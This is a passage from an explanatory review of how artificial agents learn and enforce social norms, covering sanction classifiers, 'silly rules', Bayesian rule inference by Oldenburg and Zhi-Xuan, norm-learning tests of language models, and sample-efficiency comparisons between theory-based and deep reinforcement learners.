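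One possible reason is that a successful norm removes the evidence that anything is forbidden. If a group punishes agents for planting blue, they learn not to, and the record soon stops gaining new examples of the group's disapproval. The classifier keeps adjusting its network to fit the scenes that still occur. Because the same connections also determine its estimate for blue planters, this training can overwrite what it learned about them, which machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Once the estimate for blue planters falls below 0.5, agents lose internal reward by zapping them, and the old behaviour can return.

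The forgetting comes from using one network for many judgments. The newcomer in the orchard stored each value separately and so didn't forget. A Bayesian learner who assumed that the rules hadn't changed would also keep the same posterior without new evidence.

However, the lack of evidence affects anyone who arrives after the last offence and learns only from sanctions. The classifier treats each encounter without a zap as approval, so in a perfectly obedient group it could learn that some actions are allowed but not that any are forbidden.

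Vinitsky and colleagues couldn't establish that forgetting caused the decline. They also suggest that agents may punish cooperators by accident while still exploring. When free-riders become rare, these accidents could make up much of the remaining punishment, and a classifier still in training would begin to recommend punishing cooperators. Freezing the classifier would prevent both problems, but the agents couldn't then learn another group's norms or adapt if their own group's norms changed.

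Two further tests in the cleaning game, each with ten runs, removed other parts of the design:

- When agents could learn only from the sanctions they observed themselves, they did better than agents without a classifier but worse than agents with the public record. Some of the benefit therefore comes from having more evidence, and not from the way the agents store it.
- When the internal reward for punishing with the group and the penalty for punishing against it were both 0.9, groups earned slightly less than before but still more than those without a classifier. An apple is worth 1, so it could now pay to zap an innocent agent to get one.

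The classifier also uses only a single picture, which works because an agent's colour shows what it has been doing. It could learn to recognise a thief carrying a neighbour's apples, but not someone who had broken a promise the week before.

### What pointless rules are good for

Many human rules, such as dress codes, seem to benefit nobody directly. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "silly" if obeying it brings no direct material payoff to anyone else, and "important" if it does. Silly rules may still matter greatly to the people who follow them. Among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, men keep their arrows warm in smoke and use only dark feathers. Ethnographers found that many of these practices do not improve the arrows, but others mock the one man who uses bright feathers and makes unusually long arrows.

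Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that silly rules show people whether their group still enforces its rules. In their model, the members of a group of 100 know all the rules but not how many of the others will punish violations. Belonging to the group is worthwhile only if more than half of them will. Members update their estimates by Bayes' rule, which in this case amounts to counting:

estimated share of punishers = punishers seen / (punishers seen + non-punishers seen)

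Both counts start at values that represent earlier experience. A member who starts with 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers estimates the share of punishers at 0.60, and meeting one more non-punisher lowers the estimate only to 0.59. Starting counts of 1.2 and 0.8 give the same estimate, but meeting one non-punisher lowers it to 0.40. When confidence is that low, a few chance meetings with non-punishers can lead people to leave a group worth belonging to.

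Encounters governed by silly rules let agents learn who punishes without risking anything important. In the simulations, these encounters were added to the important ones, so they didn't reduce agents' opportunities to benefit from the group. When nine in ten encounters were silly and punishers gave up little by punishing, about 75% of groups survived a loss of confidence for 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules were more likely to collapse, and those that survived lost most of their members.

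When most members were unwilling to punish rule-breakers, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. This was better for the members because the group no longer benefited them. But when members were already confident about whether others would punish, silly rules were only a burden.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found that silly rules have a different benefit. The rules give model-free agents the practice they need at punishing.

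In this simulation, eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, collect berries worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent begins to earn only 1 point per berry. By then it has eaten many other things, so it is very hard to learn which berry caused this. Agents also have a punishing beam, which takes 20 points from the user and 35 from the target.

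The researchers compared groups with no rules, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with a second taboo on a harmless berry. When an agent eats a taboo berry, the others see it change colour, but it can't see its own change. Anyone who punishes such an agent gains 15 points overall instead of losing 20. Since the offender loses 35, each punishment still lowers the group's total by 20 points.

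Agents never learned to avoid the poison without rules, but they did with either set of taboos, because punishment followed the offence much sooner than the poison took effect. Köster and colleagues then divided training into ten periods and compared the earnings of groups with one and two taboos. The groups with the silly rule earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, and the first two of these differences remained significant after correction for ten comparisons. The silly rule sped up learning but didn't give groups a clear lasting advantage.

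The order in which agents learned explains why the second taboo helped. They first stopped punishing innocent agents, then became good at punishing offenders, and only then learned to avoid taboo berries. A second taboo gives agents more offenders to practise punishing, and chasing an offender takes the same skill whichever berry it ate. Agents have to learn to avoid each berry separately, but they learn to avoid both faster once punishment is quick and reliable.

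Köster and colleagues checked this explanation by placing single agents in an empty room with one object. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish an offender and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. Among the 15 groups with only the useful taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the next fifth (a correlation of −0.79). With the silly rule, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and not statistically significant.

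The researchers chose the taboos, marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them. The simulation therefore shows how agents can learn to enforce and obey an existing rule, but not where the rule or the motive to enforce it comes from. As Köster and colleagues say, it also does not establish that human societies have silly rules for this reason.

More recent work on norms has turned to language models, as in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). *Reading the Room* (2026) is about the normative competence of such models and cites the 2018 analysis of silly rules.

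### From simulated groups to people

The three simulations show that habit-like learning can produce a new convention, and that sanctions can stabilise a norm among agents that learn this way. They don't show that people learn norms this way. Agents that infer rules, such as those of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, can also develop shared norms, so the emergence of a norm doesn't show which kind of learning produced it.

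In their study of the berry field, Köster and colleagues accept that people may first work out some conventions by reasoning, such as which side of the road to drive on, and only later follow them from habit. Their agents couldn't have reasoned this way because they couldn't plan. The researchers suggest that planning might even be necessary to overcome free-riding and get past 58%.

It is also unclear how people learn to punish. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, much enforcement may simply be people feeling good and acting friendly when behaviour is familiar, and feeling uneasy and acting less friendly when it is not. If so, people could start to enforce norms without anything like the classifier or a special reward for agreeing with the group.

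*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* says it is unknown how people learn their society's rules about punishing, and examines whether they can learn general rules by watching others punish. A newcomer who can do that needs less practice than the simulated agents did, and gains less from a ban on whistling.

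## An artificial agent that infers rules by Bayesian updating

The DeepMind agents acquired norms by adjusting values and could not consider explicit rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built an agent for the same family of games that starts with a list of possible rules, watches what others do, and infers which rules they follow. Within 300 steps it usually finds most of the rules in force, but it also comes to believe in roughly nine that are not in force.

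### A Markov game with norms

Their game resembles the orchard in the earlier examples. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby. A river gradually gets dirty, which slows regrowth until an agent cleans it. Coloured ground marks each agent's territory, but other agents can enter it. An agent's appearance shows whether it is a "cleaner", a "farmer" or an "egalitarian". Eating an apple gives a reward of 1, and every action carries a penalty of 0.01.

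A norm-augmented Markov game is an ordinary Markov game with three additions:

- A norm is a function that takes an agent's history of states and actions and returns 1 if the agent has broken the norm and 0 if it hasn't.
- Each agent has a prior probability for each possible set of norms, and updates it after seeing how the others behave.
- Each agent has a cost for breaking each norm, which represents how much it minds doing so.

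The agent multiplies this cost by the probability it gives the rule and subtracts the result from its ordinary reward. If the agent gives the rule against stealing a probability of 0.4 and the cost of breaking it is 1, a stolen apple one step away is worth 1 − 0.4 − 0.01 = 0.59.

In this framework, a norm holds if all the agents comply with it at least a certain share of the time. A set of norms is stable if the agents believe in it, comply often enough to sustain that belief, and have no incentive to do otherwise. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that a large enough penalty for violations guarantees stability, for useless norms as well as useful ones.

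### How the agent learns and acts

The agent's 68 candidate rules are 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations. A prohibition rules out an action under some condition, such as stepping onto someone else's square when it holds an apple. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when more than 30% of the river is dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. Many candidates are near-duplicates, because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan generated them by combining a few features of the game with different thresholds. Each of the three roles has seven versions of the duty to clean. Other candidates are odd, such as a ban on moving while facing east. The agent initially gives every candidate a probability of 0.05.

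To test a candidate, the learner works out how the other agents would behave if they followed it. This takes planning, because a sensible agent may pass up one apple to reach a better cluster. The value of an action a in a state s is

Q(s, a) = average over possible next states of [reward + 0.9 × V(next state)]

where V is the value of the best action available in the next state. The 0.9 discounts later rewards, so an apple ten steps away is worth only about 0.35 now. The learner estimates these values by simulating up to 20 steps ahead. It then turns them into probabilities with the softmax rule at a temperature of 1, as in the earlier calculation about passing keepers, which ignored future rewards.

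The learner then updates each rule separately:

new P(rule) ∝ P(others' actions | this is the only rule) × old P(rule)

The learner assumes that the other agents already know the rules for certain, so it doesn't need to work out what each agent believes about them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that this assumption is often untrue.

Finally, the agent decides which rules to obey. It either obeys every rule to which it assigns a probability of at least 0.95, or draws a set of rules at random according to their probabilities, obeys those for a while and draws again. While no obligation is active, it collects apples and avoids breaking prohibitions. When something triggers an obligation, it switches to a second kind of planning, in which fulfilling the obligation earns a reward of 1, and then goes back to collecting apples. If several obligations are active, it deals with them in the order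 they arose.

### Five rules in 300 steps

In the first experiment, a single learner joined a farmer, a cleaner and an egalitarian, all experienced agents who were certain of five rules. One rule prohibited taking apples where too few were left, and another prohibited taking them from someone else's territory. The other three required farmers to pay cleaners in apples, cleaners to clean the river, and egalitarians to clean it too. The learner obeyed a rule once the probability it assigned to that rule reached 0.95. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran the experiment 13 times.

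Recall is the share of the rules in force that the learner adopted, and precision is the share of the rules it adopted that were in force. The last two columns are estimates based on the average recall and precision.

| Steps | Recall | Precision | Real rules adopted | False rules adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
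| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

The learner found most of the real rules quickly, including some that it rarely saw in action. But about two thirds of the rules it adopted were false, and more observation made this worse, because in the last 75 steps it adopted about one more false rule and hardly any real ones. The learner still did better than chance, since adopting all 68 candidates would give a precision of 0.07.

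Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also varied how many rules the experienced agents followed. With only one rule in force, final precision fell to 0.06, but this corresponds to about nine false rules, compared with 11 or 12 when there were two, three or four rules. So the learner seems to infer a fairly constant number of false rules, with its precision depending mainly on how many real ones there are to find.

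The farmer's duty to pay reached an average probability of only 0.4. Farmers had to chase a moving cleaner to hand over the apples, and often failed. Learners often treated these failures as evidence that the duty didn't exist. People often infer a duty from a failed attempt. If they see someone run after a departing bus with a forgotten umbrella, they infer that the person feels obliged to return it, even if the bus gets away. A better learner would also count attempts as evidence of a duty.

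### Where the false rules come from

Learners sometimes infer false rules from regularities that have another cause. For instance, some concluded that nobody may move when more than 55% of the river is dirty. The experienced agents had no such rule, but they cleaned the river regularly, which kept the dirty share below that level.

The learner found evidence for a rule that nobody had a chance to break, probably because agents plan ahead. If they had to stand still beside a very dirty river, they would have an extra reason to clean it early, so every act of cleaning is slightly more probable under the imaginary rule.

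The learner can adopt a rule on weak evidence if it observes enough actions. For a rule's probability to rise from 0.05 to 0.95, its odds must increase by a factor of 361. The learner sees three agents take 300 actions each, and it will adopt the rule if those 900 actions are on average just 0.7% more probable with the rule than without it. A small but consistent error in its model of the other agents can therefore lead it to adopt a false rule, and watching for longer doesn't correct the error.

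Under Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's formal definition, a norm holds if everyone complies with it often enough. Everyone did comply with the ban on moving beside a very dirty river, so the ban meets the definition. They still count it as a mistake because it wasn't among the five rules the agents were following, which seems right. But the definition can't exclude the ban because it covers only Bicchieri's empirical expectations, not her normative ones.

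The other source is overlap between candidates. Suppose the real rule is "don't take apples from someone else's territory", and another candidate is "don't enter someone else's territory". Each time an agent turns away from a neighbour's apple, both candidates gain support. If the agent then walks across a bare patch of the neighbour's land, that crossing is evidence against the second candidate. It should also raise support for the first, because the untouched apples still need an explanation. Statisticians call this explaining away, and a learner that updates each rule separately can't do it.

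The next table compares updating the two candidate rules separately with updating them together. It uses the figures from the earlier softmax example, in which each untouched apple multiplies the odds of a rule by 1.86. Each walk across bare land multiplies the odds of the ban on entering by 0.54, and breaking both rules at once carries no greater penalty than breaking one.

| | Separately: no taking | Separately: no entering | Together: no taking | Together: no entering |
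|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 untouched apples | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After 5 walks across bare land as well | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.04 |

After ten apples are left untouched, the learner that evaluates each rule separately adopts both rules, although either would explain the observations. The learner that evaluates the rules together remains uncertain which one holds until the walks provide the evidence to decide. But 68 candidate rules give 2⁶⁸ possible sets, or about 3 × 10²⁰, too many for Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan to evaluate together. They suggest that future learners might first evaluate the rules individually and then combine the results.

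Some of the false rules must be harmless. An agent that never takes apples from foreign territory also obeys the eight candidates that forbid it only when few other apples are nearby. A cleaner that always acts when the river is 30% dirty also fulfils the six duties with higher thresholds. At least 14 of the 63 candidates that were not in force follow from a real rule in this way. Believing one of them counts as an error when precision is calculated, even though it doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that follows the real rules.

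The ban on moving beside a dirty river also does no harm as long as the river stays clean. But if the cleaners left and the dirt passed 55%, a learner that believed in the ban would stand still when somebody should be walking to the river to clean it. Precision alone doesn't measure how often a false rule would cause such harm. A useful test would change the conditions after training and count the harmful mistakes.

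### Apples, dry fields and new generations

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan next compared groups in which the three experienced agents followed all five rules with groups in which they followed none. With the rules, total reward kept rising and few apple fields dried out, whereas fields dried out rapidly without them. Cleaning the river made a large difference, but the ban on picking where apples were scarce did little, perhaps because saving apples for later also meant leaving them uneaten.

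These results show that the rules were beneficial. They provide less evidence about learning, because three of the four agents knew the rules from the start. A comparison with a newcomer that never learned the rules would show how much of the benefit depends on the learner.

The third experiment tested whether rules survive when the agents who know them die. It began with six agents of staggered ages, two in each role, and three of the six were experienced. When an agent died, a new one took over its role and started with a prior of 0.05 for every rule. Even when agents lived only 50 steps, so that one died about every eight steps, the ban on picking apples where they were scarce passed from one generation to the next.

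Obligations didn't reliably persist, even when agents lived for 600 steps. This surprised Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, because the lone learner had picked up the duties to clean in 300 steps. One possible reason they give is that prohibitions applied to everyone, so a new agent could learn them from five others, while a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to watch.

The second reason is that these agents drew a new set of rules every ten steps. Suppose a cleaner gives its duty a probability of 0.7, and the trip to the river takes long enough to span two draws. It completes the trip only if it draws the duty both times, which happens 49% of the time. Otherwise, it abandons the trip and goes back to collecting apples. The other cleaner sees this and becomes less sure of the duty, so it completes even fewer trips. A prohibition with the same probability would still keep the agent away from the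 apples 70% of the time. The forgetting may therefore be due more to this way of choosing rules than to the nature of obligations in general. Repeating the experiment with agents that finish each trip they start would help to settle this.

### Shared rules from nowhere

In the last experiment, three learners, one in each role, started without knowing any rules. Each drew a set of rules at random according to their probabilities, obeyed it for 15 steps, and then drew another. With 68 candidate rules, each with a starting probability of 0.05, an agent began by obeying three or four arbitrary rules. The others assumed that it was following norms it already knew, so they became more likely to try the same rules.

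For the five leading rules that ended above 0.95, the average belief rose gradually. The geometric mean (the cube root of the product of the three agents' beliefs) stayed low for longer and then rose sharply, which shows that the agents agreed late. For example, if two agents are 98% sure of a rule and the third gives it 2%, the average is 0.66 but the geometric mean is only 0.27.

The most common emergent rules were these:

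| Rule | Runs in which it emerged (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Don't move when the river is more than 55% dirty | 8 |
| Don't move when the river is more than 60% dirty | 8 |
| Egalitarians must clean when the river is more than 30% dirty | 8 |
| Don't move while facing east | 6 |
| Don't take an apple that has no other apples around it | 5 |
| Don't enter someone else's territory | 4 |
| Don't take apples from someone else's territory | 4 |
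| Don't move while facing west | 4 |

(The appendix gives these frequencies as percentages, such as 0.61%, but a rule that emerges in even one of 13 runs emerges in 7.7% of them. The figures match fractions of 13, so 0.61 must mean eight runs. Two of the rules also appear a second time with lower counts, which are left out here.)

Some of these rules are useful, but the ban on moving while facing east is pointless. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute the pointless rule to the agents' built-in dislike of breaking rules, which keeps a rule going once the agents believe in it. They expect agents that consider whether a rule is worth following to develop better rules. Pointless rules may help keep other rules in force, as in the earlier models of silly rules, but the experiment didn't test this.

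### What the agent knew before it started

The learner needed only 300 steps of watching partly because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had given it so much beforehand:

- It saw the whole state of the game and every action of every agent.
- It had a reasonably accurate model of how the world works and what the other agents want, including the fact that they like apples.
- Its list of candidates contained all the real rules.
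- It assumed that everybody follows the same rules.
- It wanted to comply with whatever rules it found.

Human newcomers to an unfamiliar orchard have some of these advantages too. They know that apples are good to eat and that the keepers probably share some rules. But they don't see everything, and nobody gives them a short list of rules certain to include the right ones.

The experiments involved no sanctions, although one of the 68 candidate rules was a duty to sanction anyone who broke a norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call the absence of sanctions perhaps the most important difference from earlier work on decentralised norm learning. They wanted to study how agents learn the content of rules, and they argue that the motive to follow rules matters less for machines because designers can often build it in. Researchers could add sanctions to the framework and separately vary how strongly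 they act as evidence of a rule and as a motive to follow it.

### Evidence from both compliance and punishment

An earlier Bayesian learner did use sanctions. In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016) simulated travellers moving through a network of 35 points. Each possible norm requires or forbids visiting a certain point, and some norms apply only after a traveller has visited another point. The learner knows which routes are possible and where each traveller wants to go. For each candidate norm, it calculates the odds that the norm exists versus there being no norms.

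Suppose there are three equally good routes to a destination, and a candidate norm forbids two of them. If travellers obey norms 99% of the time, seeing a traveller take the third route multiplies the odds of the norm, relative to no norms, by about three. Seeing one take a forbidden route divides those odds by 100.

The learner also uses sanctions as evidence. In the experiments, others noticed 99% of violations and punished 99% of those they noticed. Each step also carried a 1% chance of a groundless punishment. When a punishment immediately follows a step that a candidate norm forbids, the norm's odds rise by a factor of about 98 (0.98/0.01). When no punishment follows, they fall by a factor of about 50. The learner can therefore learn from what people avoid when nearly everyone complies, and from punishments when many people violate the norm.

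With a 1% violation rate, the learner reached a precision of 65% and a recall of 96% after 20 observed journeys. Even when travellers ignored the norms completely, its precision was 57% and its recall 74%. One earlier method learned from sanctions, and another from what agents avoided or always achieved. Both did much worse because they inferred so many norms that they treated almost every permitted route as forbidden.

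These percentages aren't comparable with those of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan. Here precision is the share of the learner's journeys that comply with the real norms, and recall is the share of permitted journeys the learner is willing to make. Cranefield and colleagues chose these measures because different norms can have the same effect. If only two routes lead on from a point, forbidding one has the same effect as requiring the other. With measures like these, harmless duplicate norms wouldn't lower a learner's score.

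The two learners have a similar weakness, because Cranefield and colleagues also judged each norm as if it were the only one. Their learner also didn't wait for a norm to become probable before obeying it. It obeyed the highest-ranking candidates, almost always 18 of them, even if some were less likely than the hypothesis of no norms. The later work's main advance is to replace a known list of routes with planning, so the learner can predict behaviour in a much richer world.

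### Successors

Sampling is one way to avoid judging rules separately. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods move at random through the possible hypotheses, spending more time on the probable ones, without listing every combination of rules. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* applies these methods to norms.

Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, tried a different remedy. They adapted Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agent to a clinic for patients with vertigo, where learning pointless rules could be dangerous. Their agents still update their belief in each rule separately, but they also try the rules out and adjust those beliefs according to how well the rules work. The two real protocols required doctors to use three particular diagnostic tests, and chief and assistant doctors to attend teaching sessions regularly.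 In each experiment, the agents considered these protocols along with six invented rules drawn from a set of 30. They learned both protocols and didn't come to believe strongly in any invalid rule.

This is encouraging, but an agent has far fewer ways to be wrong with eight candidate rules than with 68. Agents were also rewarded for following a real protocol and penalized for breaking it. They could therefore learn from this feedback which rules were genuine, which brings the method closer to learning from sanctions. A newcomer who follows or breaks an arbitrary dress code can't tell from the results whether it is in force, unless other people react.

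All these learners assume that the rules stay the same. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) discusses whether agents can adapt to drifting norms without relearning everything, and lists the hypothesis testing of Cranefield and colleagues as one way to identify norms. A Bayesian learner that has watched agents obey a rule for 1,000 steps may need a similar amount of contrary evidence to notice that they have stopped, unless its model allows for change from the start.

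Researchers have more recently tested whether language models can infer rules in this kind of setting without an explicit Bayesian calculation. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) place a model as a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar place where scripted agents follow one hidden, arbitrary norm. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm while pursuing its own goals, and a red cross marks anyone who breaks it. The newcomer must then complete new tasks without any violations, and can no longer revise its conclusion about the norm.

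Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55% of these tests in the familiar layout, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it succeeded in 91%, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm. The best human result for each norm averaged 88%, so the tasks are solvable, but this figure doesn't measure typical human performance. Reinforcement learners trained from scratch on each norm for a million steps succeeded in 8% to 13%.

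The language models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after seeing others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, believed that agents mustn't come within six squares of a member of another group. It saw other agents come that close 173 times without punishment, but kept the belief until it broke the real norm itself. With the settings of Cranefield and colleagues, two unpunished violations would turn odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a rule into odds against it. Li and colleagues didn't include an explicit Bayesian learner in the comparison, but one would probably make much better use of others' conduct, provided that the hidden norm was among its candidate rules.

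## How large the sample-efficiency gap is and what causes it

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan claim that their rule learner needs orders of magnitude less experience than learners in earlier work, comparing its 300 steps with their millions. In the berry-field study by Köster and colleagues, for example, a standard run lasted 10 million steps, about 33,000 times as many.

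The ratio is even larger for Vinitsky and colleagues' agents, which learned from public sanctions. Their berry game ran for 500 million steps, and what the agents planted changed mostly in the first 100 million. That is about 330,000 times as long as the rule learner's episode.

The arithmetic is right, but the ratios don't measure the advantage of inferring rules, because the learners differed in nearly everything else as well.

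### What the ratio compares

The figures 300 and 10 million are run lengths, not measured learning times. Köster and colleagues describe theirs as "arbitrarily chosen", and 300 steps was the length of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's episodes. Comparing sample efficiency would require both learners to reach the same level of performance, but these studies had no common scale. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan counted how many of the five real rules their learner believed in, while Köster and colleagues counted berries eaten and measured how far the field had turned one colour.

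Vinitsky and colleagues come closer to measuring how long a norm takes to learn. In a trial run, they noted when the classifier's accuracy passed 0.9, averaging its accuracy on scenes that led to a zap and scenes that didn't. On that basis, they considered stopping its training after 50 or 100 million steps. But the group's punishment habits were still forming during those steps, so the classifier was learning a changing norm.

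The three kinds of agent also had very different amounts to learn:

| | Rule learner | Berry-field agents | Classifier agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Given the full state of the game | Learned from small colour pictures | Learned from small colour pictures |
| Movement | Given a planner that knows what each action does | Learned from scratch | Learned from scratch |
| How the world works | Given a reasonably accurate model | Learned, including which berries they liked | Learned, including which berries they liked |
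| What the rule is | Learned from a list of 68 candidates | Never represented as a rule | Learned by the classifier, without a list |
| Whether to obey | Given a built-in cost for breaking rules | Learned from berry rewards | Learned from being zapped, with a built-in reward for punishing as the group does |
| Whether a rule existed yet | Yes, three experienced agents followed five | No, 24 beginners had to create a convention | No, 16 beginners had to create a norm |

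The first three rows probably account for most of the millions of steps. In the earlier orchard example, which left out seeing and moving, a model-free newcomer who stored 20 separate values needed about 140 punished thefts. Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 would raise that to about 14,000, still far short of 10 million. A network that starts with random weights also has to learn that two different pictures both show a neighbour's apple tree, and that stepping forward brings the tree closer.

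Having to create a norm, the difference in the last row, doesn't by itself push the count into the millions. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan started three learners without any rules, shared rules emerged within 300 steps anyway. But those learners still had the list of candidate rules, the model of the world and the built-in tendency to comply. Many of the rules they settled on were also pointless, whereas the berry agents had to find a convention that fed them.

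The classifier agents also weaken the usual reading of the ratio, because they are hybrids rather than purely model-free. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan accordingly call this earlier work "primarily" model-free. These agents store a learned representation of what the group disapproves of, but they still took tens of millions of steps to learn, so storing one is apparently not enough to learn in hundreds.

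No benchmark that tests both kinds of learner supports the ratio. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan didn't train a model-free agent in their game, though they could have, since they built it from the same family of games that Vinitsky and colleagues used. The NormGym tests left out explicit Bayesian learners, so they don't provide the comparison either.

### How many examples a list of rules requires

A rule learner could still have an advantage after these differences are removed, partly because it chooses from a short list of candidate rules. A standard result from learning theory shows how much a short list helps.

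Suppose a learner sees random cases, each with a correct label, "allowed" or "forbidden", and the true rule is among its candidates. H is the set of candidates and |H| is how many there are. Call a candidate bad if it mislabels more than a share ε of cases. A bad candidate agrees with one random example with a probability of at most 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them survives all m examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, the learner needs

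m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With ε and δ both at 0.05, the learner has a 95% chance of ending up with a rule that is right about at least 95% of cases. If exactly one of the 68 candidates is in force, 145 examples are enough. If any combination of them might be in force, there are 2⁶⁸ possibilities, and about 1,000 examples are enough. That is about seven times as many examples for about 4 × 10¹⁸ times as many possibilities, because each doubling of the number of possibilities adds only about 14 examples.

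The proof covers any learner that picks a candidate consistent with all the examples, whether or not it uses Bayes' rule. One such learner starts at the top of the list and moves down whenever an example contradicts the current candidate. It has no priors or probabilities, yet it would also need only 145 examples. Much of the rule learner's advantage over a network therefore comes from the restricted list of candidates.

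Priors help when the list of rules is very long or infinite, as with the grammar described earlier. The learner can then replace ln|H| with ln(1/P(R)), where P(R) is the rule's prior. "Don't pick on somebody else's plot" had a prior of 1/32 in the coin-toss version of the grammar, so learning it would take 130 examples. The version restricted to apples had a prior of 1/512 and would take 185. A Bayesian learner can also tolerate outliers, which gives it another advantage over a learner that requires perfect consistency.

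The classifier of Vinitsky and colleagues had no list of candidate rules. Judging by its layer sizes, it had roughly 150,000 adjustable weights or more. At 32 bits per weight, the formula gives about 66 million examples. That number is a worst-case guarantee, and networks usually learn from far fewer examples, so its closeness to the number of steps they trained for is a coincidence. Still, each adjustment of the classifier used up to 1,056 labelled scenes, about as many as the formula gives for every combination of the 68 rules, and the classifier needed a great many adjustments. The scenes were not independent of one another, but the network was also choosing among vastly more possibilities.

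The formula needs some care when applied to norms:

- Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner had no labels. It saw 900 actions by three other agents, most of which had little to do with any particular rule, and it had to guess why they did what they did.
- An error rate of 5% can hide an entire rule. If the river is dirty in only 3% of the cases, a learner that knows nothing of the duty to clean it can still be right 97% of the time.
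- The formula gives a number that is always enough, and a learner that chooses its own examples may need far fewer. A newcomer who could ask a keeper "would this be allowed?", and whose questions each ruled out half the remaining candidates, would identify one rule out of 68 after seven answers.

A value learner can also benefit from a restricted list. In the orchard example, one shared feature, "this tree is on somebody else's plot", cut punished thefts from 140 to 15. A comparison that gives the rule learner the 68 candidates and the value learner raw pictures therefore confounds what each learner stores with what it knew beforehand.

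### People, a theory learner and deep networks on the same games

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) provides a better-controlled comparison, testing people and several artificial learners on the same 90 video games. The games have no social norms, but each has hidden rules, such as which objects are deadly and which open doors.

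Three hundred people took part, with 20 playing each game. The instructions named the keys and told players to work out the rest. Every object was a plain coloured block, and the colours differed from player to player, so players could not tell from an object's appearance whether it was dangerous, as they might with a picture of a skull. Each game had four to six levels with the same rules but different layouts.

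The theory learner, EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent), describes a game in a small language that covers how each type of object moves, what happens when two types touch, and how the player wins or loses. It uses Bayes' rule to score descriptions against its observations, then simulates moves under the most probable description to find a plan. When the effect of two types touching is still unknown, it plans moves to test it.

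The main deep reinforcement learner was Double DQN, or DDQN, which trains a network to estimate the value of each action. Tsividis and colleagues measured efficiency as

efficiency = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

In the game Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA and the median person won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, which gives an efficiency of at least 0.005. DDQN won the first level as fast as people did, but it needed 250,000 steps to win two levels and did not win a third within a million. Counting only the steps up to its second win, its efficiency is 0.0000032, about 1,600 times lower.

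Tsividis and colleagues found that EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games, and better than people's in about two thirds. DDQN was typically about 1,000 times less efficient than people. It was more than 100 times less efficient in 67 games, more than 1,000 times in 45 and more than 10,000 times in 22. Rainbow, a later network that combines several improvements to this method, did no better on average. People usually finished a game within 1,000 actions, and at that point both networks were still moving at random.

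People and EMPA touched deadly objects only a handful of times before avoiding them, while DDQN touched them hundreds or thousands of times. This count is the closest measure in these games to the number of apples a newcomer steals. It matters more than the step count if each mistake hurts somebody.

The experiment also shows that Bayesian inference wasn't enough on its own. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced EMPA's deliberate exploration with largely random exploration, or removed parts of its planner, it failed at many more games, and its failure rate was comparable to DDQN's. These weakened versions inferred rules in the same way, but they either rarely reached the events they needed to learn the rules from or couldn't turn the rules they had inferred into a winning plan.

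EMPA also gives every game description the same prior. With ten types of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ descriptions, for which the formula above gives about 1,800 labelled examples. EMPA often finished with less experience than that, partly because it chose what to investigate and partly because one collision can show exactly what two objects do to each other. Its speed comes from its description language, exploration and planning, not from a prior that favours some descriptions over others.

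The comparison also has confounds. EMPA received a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't have to learn to detect them. Its hypotheses are in the same language that programmers used to write the games, so they nearly always included the true description. Tsividis and colleagues used the deep networks to estimate how much a machine could gain from humanlike built-in knowledge, and they say they don't regard the networks as a rival account of how people learn. They leave open whether EMPA would do as well in a world that fits its language less closely.

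Norms fit that language poorly. EMPA assumes that an interaction always has the same effect, so it can learn that effect from a single collision. In an orchard where keepers catch one theft in five, a newcomer who made this assumption and got away with the first theft would conclude that stealing was safe. The thousandfold gain on these games, which came from several advantages combined, therefore doesn't give an estimate of the gain for norms.

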